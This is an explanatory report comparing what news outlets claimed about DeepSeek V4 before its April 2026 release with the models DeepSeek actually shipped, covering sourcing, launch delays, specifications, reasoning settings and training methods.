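# What was reported about DeepSeek V4 before its release, and what DeepSeek shipped

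## DeepSeek and the terms used to describe its models

DeepSeek V4 is a family of large language models (programs that learn from text how to produce more of it) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The press expected it in early March 2026, and DeepSeek released a preview, its first public version, on 24 April. The preview could take in very long texts, as the press had predicted, and was larger than the press had suggested. It could not generate images or video, which the Financial Times had listed among V4's abilities.

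### The company and its models up to December 2025

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China, and grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades on the output of statistical models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and co-founded High-Flyer in 2015. According to Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia graphics processors in 2021, before the United States limited their export to China. Acquaintances thought it was a quirky hobby, and one business partner recalled that he wanted a cluster of 10,000 chips. Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intelligence.

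*Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) reports that High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, and *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026), published the day V4 was released, still named the fund as DeepSeek's owner. *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT Home in November 2026, put Liang's direct and indirect stake at about 67.4 per cent after two funding rounds that brought in the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and about thirty others. The first round was in June 2026, so DeepSeek had no outside investors that it had to explain its plans to while the press was writing about the unreleased V4.

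DeepSeek released V3, the model that made it well known, on 26 December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which covers the official training run but not the earlier research and trial runs. Even so, the sum was surprisingly small. Gordon recalls that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it a "joke of a budget".

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3's base version, the network before it is trained for conversation, using reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to better scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first experiment, R1-Zero, in which the model produced 16 answers to each question and the training procedure compared each answer's score with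 the group's average. The score depended only on whether the final result was correct and the answer followed a prescribed layout. The model was shown no worked examples of good reasoning, but its answers grew longer and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training for R1, some of them on conversational examples. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) said that R1 performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it commercially.

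The stock market reacted a week later, on Monday 27 January. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 per cent and the company lost $593 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to a Reuters story published in The Kathmandu Post as *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025). The Nasdaq index lost 3.1 per cent. DeepSeek's free app had just overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store, and investors worried that if good models could be this cheap, the world might need fewer chips and data centres than they had priced in. Some analysts thought the selloff was an overreaction, and prices did recover. But DeepSeek's next model was now a subject for the financial press, even before its release.

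V4 took fifteen months to arrive. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists only updates to V3 and R1 in that time: V3-0324 in March 2025, R1-0528 in May, V3.1 in August, V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp in September, and V3.2 on 1 December. Some of these were more than fixes. V3.1 combined V3's quick answers and R1-style reasoning in a single model with two modes, and R1 received no update of its own after that. Still, the main version number stayed at 3, and reporters counted V4 as the first major release since R1.

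### What a specification consists of

Most of what the press reported about V4 was a specification, a short list of quantities that describe a model's size and capacity. DeepSeek published V3's specification, so V3 is a convenient example.

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and rules for multiplying and adding them. Training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they stay fixed. V3 has 671 billion total parameters. Running it requires enough memory to hold all of them, close to 700 gigabytes in the form DeepSeek published.

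V3 does not use the lot at every step, though. For each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, it calculates with only 37 billion parameters, and these are its active parameters. The saving comes from a design with the name "mixture of experts". In an ordinary, "dense" model every token passes through every parameter. In most of V3's layers, 256 small blocks of calculation, the experts, take the place of one big one, and beside them stands one shared expert that processes everything. A router, which is itself a small trained component, scores the 256 for each token and sends the token to the best eight. (The word "expert" promises a bit much. Nobody assigns one block to law and another to chemistry; whatever division of labour there is emerges in training.)

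Each token uses 9 of the 257 experts, or 3.5 per cent, and 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters, or 5.5 per cent (about one eighteenth). The parameter share is higher because parts of the model outside the experts run for every token, including attention, which relates each token to the ones before it.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the design is meant to add parameters without a matching rise in computation. Conventional versions route each token to one or two large experts. DeepSeek, the paper explains, splits each expert into several smaller ones and activates proportionally more of them, which keeps the amount of computation the same but greatly increases the number of possible combinations. For example, a model that uses 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four, the model uses 8 of 64, which allows more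 than 4.4 billion combinations.

A model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters determine roughly how much calculation goes into each token, and therefore much of its speed and price. A headline figure of "a trillion parameters" gives only the total. The two figures don't necessarily grow in proportion. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) gives 46.7 billion total and 13 billion active parameters for Mixtral-8x7B, an older model by the French company Mistral. V3 is more than fourteen times as large but needs less than three times the calculation per token.

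Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in V3's case. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Training data and prices are also measured in tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and it charges customers per million.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once, including instructions, attached documents, the conversation so far and the model's own answer. DeepSeek first trained V3 on stretches of about 4,000 tokens, then extended the window to 32,000 and finally to 128,000. By Gordon's conversion of a million tokens to about 750,000 words, 128,000 tokens is about 96,000 words, the length of a fairly long novel. A large window does not guarantee good work on long texts. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly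 available models, writes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that V4's million-token window is "just capacity, not performance", and that its usefulness depends on how many computing resources each further token takes once the window is nearly full.

The last term is "open weights". A model has open weights if its developer publishes its weights, in practice another word for parameters, for anyone to download, run and modify. DeepSeek and most journalists call its models "open source", although DeepSeek does not publish its training data. Open weights also let outsiders check a model's specifications. V3's files appeared online before any announcement or description, and the programmer Willison used them to report, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, that the model had 256 experts, used 8 per token and took up 687.9 gigabytes. He counted 685 billion parameters, 14 billion more than DeepSeek's figure,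 because the files include an extra module for predicting more than one token ahead. The files don't show which chips and data were used to train the model or how much the training cost, so outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word on those points, even after a release.

### Two meanings of "multimodal"

One of the claims about V4 depends on the meaning of "multimodal". A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, video or sound. People call a model multimodal if it handles more than one, whether it takes the data as input or produces it as output.

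In multimodal understanding, a model takes in a picture and responds with text, as when a chatbot uses a photo of a restaurant bill to work out what each of four friends owes. In multimodal generation, a model produces a picture, for example from the prompt "a fox asleep in the snow". Many models are good at the first but can't do the second, because producing an image requires components that describing one does not.

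When DeepSeek (2024) announced V3, it told users to look forward to "multimodal support" without explaining what that would include. According to the summary in TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026), the Financial Times reported in early 2026 that V4 would generate text, images and video. In August 2026 DeepSeek added what it called a "multimodal vision understanding model" to the V4 family. That model interprets images rather than generating them, so its release does not confirm the report, though the word "multimodal" could make it seem to.

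### Why nobody could check the claims in advance

Before a model is released, the public cannot inspect its files, so the credibility of a report depends on its sources, and most of these sources were never publicly identified. TechNode attributed the claims to "people familiar with the matter", which could mean an engineer who had seen the model's configuration or a supplier who had heard about it secondhand. DeepSeek and the two chipmakers in the story, Huawei and Cambricon, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

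A source's claim can also be true when it is made but false by the release. A developer normally fixes a model's size before the main training run, because changing it afterwards means redoing much of the work, so an insider could know the size months ahead. A launch date can slip until the last day. On 10 April, five weeks after the expected launch, TechCentral.ie's *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026) described V4 as "nowhere in sight". A developer can also move a feature such as image generation to a later model. When a claim about V4 turned out false, then, outsiders couldn't tell whether the source was bad or DeepSeek had changed its plans.

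DeepSeek also changed V4 after its release. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), presents a "preview version". In July, DeepSeek replaced the smaller of the two models with an official version that had the same architecture and size, redoing only the last stage of training. Scores on programming tasks rose considerably. Claims about how well V4 codes therefore depend on the version, unlike claims about its size.

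Repetition probably misled readers more than anything else, because it looks like confirmation. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals* draws on the same Financial Times story as TechNode's article. Four days before the release, CnTechPost's *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following researcher's tweet* (2026) wrote that V4 "is expected to feature a trillion-parameter scale" and a million-token window, but did not mention who expected this. It credited the launch month to "domestic media". The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* took the claim that DeepSeek had worked with Huawei and Cambricon from Reuters, which had taken it from the news site The Information. TechNode printed nearly the same sentence but credited the Financial Times. Three articles therefore go back to two newsrooms at most, and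 possibly to one.

News reports also lose details, even about models that anyone can download. The Reuters story about the market fall put V3's cost at under $6 million but omitted the proviso that this covered only the official training run. It also dated the model to 10 January 2025, two weeks too late. Readers could correct both mistakes from DeepSeek's own documents. For V4, they had no published specification to check reports against until 24 April. DeepSeek (2026) ended its announcement that day by asking readers to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company.

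## The reports and the release date

As late as 10 April 2026, two weeks before the release, DeepSeek had said nothing publicly about when V4 would come out. Every date in circulation came from journalists, most of whom were repeating other journalists' reports. The main outlets with their own sources were The Information (an American subscription site that covers technology companies), the news agency Reuters, the Financial Times and the Chinese outlet Chuangzhiji. The French news agency AFP also covered the wait, drawing on outside analysts.

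| Date (2026) | Newsroom | Sources | Expected launch | Main claims about V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | The Information | two people with direct knowledge | mid-February | better than Claude and GPT at coding |
| 25 February | Reuters | two people, and one US official | around Lunar New Year, no source given | early access for Huawei, none for Nvidia and AMD |
| 27 February | Financial Times | two people | just before 4 March | generates text, images and video; tuned for Huawei and Cambricon chips |
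| 18 March | Reuters | Chinese outlets | April | about a trillion parameters, a million-token window |
| 3 April | The Information | five people, on the chip orders | the next few weeks | can run on Huawei's latest chips |
| second week of April | AFP | two named analysts, other media | none | none of its own |
| 10 April | Chuangzhiji | an internal message from Liang Wenfeng, on the date | late April | a trillion parameters, a million-token window |

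### January and February

On 10 December 2025, The Information reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States bars the export of these chips to China, and the six people said smugglers had brought them in.

The Information's report of 9 January named V4, and its opening lines put the launch only "in the coming weeks". The more exact date, mid-February, spread through summaries such as the Reuters one that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran as *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026). Reuters added that it could not immediately verify the report, and the two sources had warned that the date might change. DeepSeek employees had run the coding tests on the company's internal benchmarks.

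On 18 February, the day after Lunar New Year, the newsletter post *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* noted "nothing official from DeepSeek". It also reported that when users asked DeepSeek's chatbot who it was, it now answered that it had a context window of one million tokens, nearly eight times that of V3.2. A test version of V4 would explain the answer, but a chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence.

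Reuters reported on 25 February, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks to adapt their software to V4, while Nvidia and AMD got no access. Reuters attributed this to two people familiar with the matter. Developers usually let the big chipmakers see a model before launch, and DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia's engineers in the past. In the same story, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips in mainland China, might remove the technical traces of them, and planned to say publicly that it had used Huawei's chips. This overlaps with The Information's December report, but the official works for the government that imposed the export ban, so the allegation needs more support than one unnamed official's word.

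Reuters gave no source for the launch date. It wrote that people had expected V4 around the Lunar New Year holiday, which had begun eight days earlier.

The Financial Times followed with a report on 27 February. *DeepSeek Poised to Unveil Latest AI Model*, from PYMNTS, an American site that mostly covers payments, summarises it fairly fully. Two sources told the Financial Times that DeepSeek planned to release V4, that the model could generate pictures, video and text, and that DeepSeek had worked with Huawei and Cambricon to optimise it for their newest chips. The launch was to come just before the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of China's parliament and its main political advisory body, which began on 4 March. Hwang, a reporter at the South Korean site Digital Today, dates the Financial Times article to 28 February, but time zones could explain the difference.

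The summaries differ on who supplied the launch date. TechNode attributes it to "people familiar with the matter", whereas PYMNTS cites the two sources for the model's abilities and the chip work, and attributes the timing to the article as a whole. The sources may have named the week, or the journalists may have inferred it from a vaguer "soon" and the political calendar. The suggestion that the meetings could help establish DeepSeek as a national champion seems to be the newspaper's own comment.

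### March and April

DeepSeek had not released V4 when the Two Sessions opened. By mid-March the expected release date had moved to April, this time because of reports from Chinese outlets. TechBriefly's *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent Hunyuan AI model set for April launch* (2026) attributes the April date to Whale Lab, a Chinese technology outlet, which also expected a Tencent model that month. TechBriefly doesn't mention Whale Lab's source.

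Two days later Reuters wrote about Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model that many took for V4 but that Xiaomi had made. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran the story as *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026). The reporters had questioned the chatbot and interviewed engineers, who disagreed about its origin. The story's information about V4, though, is second-hand. Reuters attributes V4's supposed specifications to "local media" and the April launch to "Chinese outlets".

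The Information reported on V4 again on 3 April. In *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*, Liu wrote that the launch was "likely in the next few weeks" and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's upcoming chips to prepare for it. According to an AFP article that The Standard published the following week, the figures came from five people with direct knowledge of the orders. Several companies would have records of a bulk order, so this claim was probably better supported than most. AFP asked DeepSeek, Huawei and all three buyers, and none would comment. Its article also described V4 as "said to be multimodal", without naming a source.

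On 10 April, a report attributed the date to a named person for the first time. According to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release*, Chuangzhiji had learned that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told staff in an internal communication that V4 would launch in late April. The date was right, but the report was hearsay, since Chuangzhiji's source was anonymous and DeepSeek did not react.

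On 8 April, DeepSeek added a "Quick Mode" and an "Expert Mode" to the chatbot on its website, and CnTechPost reported speculation that Expert Mode ran a light test version of V4. Whether or not it did, DeepSeek directed users to V4 through "Expert Mode / Instant Mode" in its 24 April announcement.

### What the copies added

Reuters cited its own sources for the early access for Chinese chipmakers and the American official's allegation. It consistently credited The Information for the coding results and the mid-February launch, and Chinese media for the trillion parameters, the million-token window and the April launch. The Financial Times had its own sources for image and video generation and for the work with Huawei and Cambricon. As far as their stories and the summaries of them show, neither newsroom had its own source for the trillion-parameter figure. PYMNTS, TechNode and the London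 newspaper The Independent, in *DeepSeek to release long-awaited AI model to challenge ChatGPT* (2026), gave no parameter count in their accounts of the Financial Times article.

The Independent's summary is also short, but it keeps its sources separate. It credits the claim about images and video to the Financial Times and the reported snub of Nvidia to "a separate report from Reuters", so readers can tell which newsroom to doubt if one of the claims turns out to be wrong.

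Smaller sites tended to merge the reports. On 3 March the AI news site Skila, in its article *DeepSeek V4* (2026), described V4 as a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and credited the news of its coming release to the Financial Times, whose article it misdated to 2 March. A reader would naturally assume that the parameter count also came from the Financial Times. The Financial Times had reported that DeepSeek worked with two Chinese chipmakers to optimise V4 for their hardware. Dear Hueman's *DeepSeek V4 Is Coming Next Week* (2026) turned this into the first major frontier model "built entirely on domestic Chinese hardware", which implies that DeepSeek had also trained it on Chinese chips. A month later the larger German site The Decoder similarly went beyond Liu's report that V4 would be able to run on Huawei's chips, adding "entirely" in the title of its article *Deepseek v4 will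 reportedly run entirely on Huawei chips*.

Some sites announced a launch that had not happened. On 9 March, Silicon Wire's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) said that DeepSeek "has released V4", with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, under the Apache 2.0 licence. A note under the article says that AI agents researched, wrote and edited it, and that all its facts come from public filings, official statements and verified data. Noqta's *DeepSeek V4 Launches with 1 Trillion Parameters, Challenging Western AI Dominance*, an undated page from a Tunisian web company, says that V4 "officially launched" in time for the Two Sessions and that it generates sound as well as images and video. Yet the page describes the model's prices, 10 to 30 cents per million input tokens, as "projected", and later says that DeepSeek "plans to release" it under Apache 2.0. On 7 April, Hackermouse's *DeepSeek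 V4* announced that the model was "launching today".

DeepSeek lists no model release between V3.2, on 1 December 2025, and the V4 preview. The larger preview model has 49 billion active parameters and an MIT licence. Silicon Wire and Noqta both reported 32 billion active parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. Two writers who each had access to the facts are unlikely to make the same two mistakes, so one page probably copied the other, or both copied a third. Noqta cites a site called AI2Work as its source.

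### The missed dates

DeepSeek released the preview on Friday 24 April. (The newsletter ChinaTalk gives 23 April, presumably because it was still Thursday in America.) The launch came nearly ten weeks after the mid-February date and seven weeks after the opening of the Two Sessions. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported that The Information had also pointed to mid-April, about a week too early. Whale Lab correctly predicted April and Chuangzhiji correctly predicted late April, though their predictions were easier to make because the release was only weeks away.

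It looks more likely that DeepSeek changed its plans than that the sources in January and February were wrong. The Information and the Financial Times each cited two people who expected a launch soon. Reuters' sources described chipmakers already adapting their software to the model, and the chatbot's million-token answer dates from the same weeks. These reports fit a model that was nearly ready by the end of February. But an engineer at a chip supplier could know the model was nearly ready without knowing the launch date, and neither The Information nor the Financial Times said where its sources worked.

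V4 came out later than the press had reported it would, but DeepSeek had not promised a date for the preview. It did not explain the timing in its announcement.

### Explanations for the delay

The most detailed explanation comes from Zhou Xinyu, a journalist at the Beijing technology outlet 36Kr. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translates part of Zhou's article. Zhou gives two reasons, which are that DeepSeek had to move its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips and that the way it made decisions internally had changed. Zhou writes that the company had a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025. An unnamed insider recalled that staff disagreed about the direction of training and that Liang made demands that were hard to compromise on.

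The Financial Times had reported something similar in 2025 about a model that the press then called R2. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Ascend chips after R1, but the team could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers on site. The two newsrooms, which both relied on unnamed sources, may well be describing the same failure. If they worked independently, their agreement makes the account more believable.

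But trouble in mid-2025 could only explain why V4 did not arrive that year. It can't easily explain why a model that the Financial Times expected within days took another seven weeks. A better explanation for that delay is the work of getting the trained model to run well on Huawei's chips. According to Reuters' summary of The Information's April report, published in Khaleej Times as *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026), DeepSeek spent several months rewriting parts of the model's underlying code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer. TrendForce, citing Chinese coverage of the same report, adds that DeepSeek could have released V4 earlier, and that the mid-April date nearly coincided with the rollout of Huawei's new Ascend 950PR. DeepSeek may have waited for Huawei's chip, although nobody with direct knowledge has said so on the record.

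After the release, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster China Central Television, gave a more flattering version of the same story. It wrote that DeepSeek had put deep integration with Ascend ahead of rapid releases and had spent months reworking its software. Bloomberg reported this in an article that The Edge Singapore published as *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). Unlike most of the other sources, the account has a known publisher, but that publisher has a reason to present a late product as a patriotic choice. Bloomberg's article mentions no confirmation from anyone at DeepSeek.

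The named sources were outsiders reasoning from public information. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told AFP that moving from Nvidia to domestic chips takes "substantial re-engineering" and can slow development. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, thought the wait suggested difficulty building advanced models without free access to Nvidia's best hardware. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What DeepSeek V4's Sustained Delay Reveals About China's Hardware-Constrained AI Development Track* (2026) was more cautious than its title suggests and advised readers to treat the Ascend explanation as secondary analysis that DeepSeek had not confirmed.

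Staff losses may have contributed to the delay. ChinaTalk cites a survey by Fan Jialai of the Shanghai news site The Paper, who counted core contributors who had left for Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. Departures are easier to verify than a failed training run, but nobody has shown how many weeks they added. DeepSeek was also short of money. The Information, citing five people, reported on 17 April that DeepSeek was seeking outside investors for the first time, and 36Kr's insiders said it needed funds to train larger models and keep its staff. The preview came out a week later, but none of these outlets reported that DeepSeek timed the release for the investors.

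Adapting V4 to Huawei's chips is therefore the best-supported explanation, with several newsrooms behind it, but it has no named source from inside DeepSeek.

### Release day and later versions

DeepSeek ended its 24 April announcement with a reminder that began "Amid recent attention" and said that statements from other channels "do not reflect our views". The reminder did not name, confirm or deny any report. A reader who had relied only on DeepSeek's own channels since January would have avoided every missed date and false launch, but would have learned nothing about V4's timing until the day it appeared.

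On 29 June, DeepSeek itself scheduled the official version for mid-July and announced new prices that doubled the charge for API use during working hours, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). (An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software use a model.) The company missed that date too, by about two weeks for V4-Flash and four for V4-Pro. Because DeepSeek was about a month late for a date it had set itself, a delay of some weeks in the spring needs no dramatic explanation.

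| Date (2026) | Release | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4 preview | V4-Pro and V4-Flash, both text-only |
| 31 July | V4-Flash-0731 | official V4-Flash |
| 13 August | V4-Pro-0813 | official V4-Pro |
| 21 August | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | experimental V4-Flash that also interprets images |
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash | new architecture, 552 billion parameters, interprets images |
| 17 October | V4.1-Flash-1017 | update of V4.1-Flash |

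The July release was partial. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) noted that it did not include the V4-Pro that customers were waiting for, and TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) noted that it reached only the API, while the app and the website kept their old models. The cheaper V4-Flash had beaten the April preview of V4-Pro in several independent tests, according to a Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026). Two weeks after the July release, DeepSeek released the official V4-Pro on the API, the app and the website together, and raised its API prices for both models.

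Bloomberg described the vision model as an experimental addition to a text-only system in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026). Three weeks later, V4.1-Flash had vision built in. It has 552 billion parameters, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). That makes it nearly twice as large as V4-Flash, although its name suggests a minor revision. DeepSeek said the October update scored higher, finished tasks faster and wrote shorter answers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

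DeepSeek's list of announcements, which runs to 13 November, does not include V4.1-Pro. The last entry announces API services including web search, file reading, speech recognition and speech synthesis. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) that the company published a risk-management framework in early December. The framework sets conditions for future releases, including restrictions on publishing weights, so outsiders may be unable to check the specifications of DeepSeek's most capable future models.

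## A general-purpose model rather than a reasoning model

V4 is both a general-purpose model and a reasoning model, so calling it general-purpose "unlike R1" was only half right. The contrast looks like a journalist's interpretation rather than a claim from someone who had seen the model. In January, The Information called V4 a "next-generation AI model" and a successor to V3. In February, Reuters called it the "upcoming flagship model" in The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. According to PYMNTS's summary, the Financial Times article described V4 as "multimodal" and mentioned the "R1 reasoning model" only to date DeepSeek's last major release. A reader could easily mistake those two labels for a contrast.

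The phrase "general-purpose" appears neither in PYMNTS's summary nor in Reuters' stories of February and March. Some developers clearly expected V4 to reason. In the March story, which The Express Tribune ran, the engineer Daniel Dewhurst thought that Hunter Alpha's style of reasoning was probably the strongest sign that it came from DeepSeek. (It came from Xiaomi.)

DeepSeek called V4 "a general-purpose AI model" only once it was out. The phrase appears in the model card (DeepSeek, 2026), a short description of V4 for customers and regulators, which says the model suits everyday questions and general agent tasks. The card does not mention R1. DeepSeek may have chosen the phrase because "general-purpose AI model" is also a legal category in the European Union's AI Act.

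### How the V and R lines merged

V3 and R1 shared a base network, but long reinforcement learning taught R1 to reason before every reply. This made R1 better at mathematics than V3, but slower. DeepSeek's R1 paper listed tool use and structured output among the model's weaknesses. DeepSeek had also trained V3 partly on solutions from an early R1-type model, so the two were never entirely separate.

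Users could choose between V3 and R1 in DeepSeek's chatbot, which ran on both models, as Hwang notes. Programmers using the API asked for "deepseek-chat" to get V3 or "deepseek-reasoner" to get R1. After V3.1 combined the two behaviours in August 2025, these names selected different modes of the same model. V3.2 then added tool use during reasoning. It could call a tool, read the result and continue from its earlier reasoning, which it discarded only when the user sent a new message. DeepSeek also released a variant for especially long reasoning under a V name, V3.2-Speciale. By the time of the first report about V4, DeepSeek had not released an R model for more than seven months.

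DeepSeek retired the old model names with V4. They pointed to V4-Flash until 24 July 2026, then stopped working. Software that still requested "deepseek-reasoner" in May was therefore using V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, with reasoning switched on.

V4 also keeps its reasoning for longer in conversations that involve tools. It retains all of its earlier reasoning even after the user sends a new message, so it doesn't have to work out again where a long task stands. In ordinary chat it still discards the old reasoning, because keeping it would fill the context window with little benefit.

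### Three settings

V4-Pro and V4-Flash each have three settings. In Non-think, the model answers immediately. In Think High, it writes its reasoning between two markers, then answers. Think Max uses the same format, but DeepSeek's software precedes the conversation with an instruction that demands "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to write down every hypothesis it rejects.

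The model's parameters are the same in all three settings. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for the different levels of effort, each with its own context window and length penalty (a deduction for long answers), and later merged them. In its tests of knowledge and reasoning, DeepSeek allowed V4 about 8,000 tokens in Non-think, 128,000 in High and 384,000 in Max. Reasoning counts as output, which cost V4-Pro customers $3.48 per million tokens at launch, according to Willison. An answer that used the whole allowance would cost about 3 cents in Non-think and $1.34 in Max.

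The table gives V4-Pro's scores, in per cent.

| Test | Content | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | short questions about facts | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions from many fields | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
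| HMMT, February 2026 | a student mathematics competition | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex | very hard competition mathematics | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |

Most of the gain comes from turning reasoning on. On the HMMT problems, Think High nearly triples the score, and Max adds only a further 1.2 points. Max is worth using mainly on the hardest problems, such as those in Apex. Reasoning helps much less on MMLU-Pro, where the answer often depends on recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, unusually, High barely helps but Max adds almost 12 points. Perhaps the model needs lengthy reasoning to recall several candidate answers and check them against each other.

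Differences in the prompts make the mathematics scores slightly harder to compare across modes. DeepSeek's standard prompt asked the model to "reason step by step", so even in Non-think mode it could include some working in its visible answer. V4-Pro in Max mode got a different prompt, which asked for a rigorous proof, so some of the small gain from High to Max may come from the wording.

V4-Flash's scores show that reasoning can make up for a model's smaller size in mathematics, but not in factual recall. In Max mode it scored 94.8 per cent on HMMT, almost level with V4-Pro, although it uses about a quarter of the active parameters. In Non-think mode it beat V4-Pro on the same test, 40.8 to 31.7. But on SimpleQA-Verified, V4-Flash scored only 34.1 per cent in Max mode, less than V4-Pro scored without any reasoning, because reasoning can't recover facts that a model never stored.

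When the official V4-Pro came out in August, DeepSeek (2026) offered both models with three effort levels and recommended low for simple tasks, high for daily agent work and max for complex tasks.

### How DeepSeek trained one model to do both

V4 gained most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learned to predict text. DeepSeek added the three settings in post-training, which had two stages.

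In the first stage, DeepSeek turned the base model into separate specialists for domains such as mathematics, coding, following instructions and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Each specialist began with supervised fine-tuning, which takes a prompt with a good answer and adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce that answer, token by token. Because the model learns by imitation, this method depends on having good answers.

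Reinforcement learning came next, with the method that had produced R1, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). From the comparison with the group's average, the procedure calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = the answer's score − the group's average score

GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from that answer's score. The original version also divides the result by the spread of the scores. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model should be doing. GRPO uses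 the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

A program can check a sum or test code, but it can't easily score an essay. For such tasks, developers usually train a separate reward model on many human judgements to give each answer a single score. DeepSeek instead had V4 judge the answers against written criteria, and used reinforcement learning to improve V4's judging as well. DeepSeek reports that this required only a small set of human annotations. The risk is that V4 will overlook the same faults when judging an answer as it did when writing it.

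The second stage merged the specialists. V3.2's training had ended with reinforcement learning on several kinds of task at once, and DeepSeek replaced that step with on-policy distillation. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. In the simplest version the student studies text that the teacher wrote. "On-policy" means that the student writes the text itself and the teachers' probabilities serve as the correction, so it gets help with the mistakes it really makes, including ones that a good teacher would never have made. V4 had more than ten teachers. Training minimised this quantity:

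L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ stands for the student's probabilities, π_Eᵢ for those of specialist i, and wᵢ for the weight DeepSeek gave that specialist. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical, and about 0.83 if the student gives two possible tokens 80 and 20 per cent and the specialist gives them 20 and 80.

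A method that needs less computation estimates the divergence from only the token that the student picked. DeepSeek found this noisy and often unstable, so it compared the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, more than 100,000 entries, at every step. According to DeepSeek, distillation largely avoids the loss of ability that often follows when developers average several models' parameters or train on mixed tasks.

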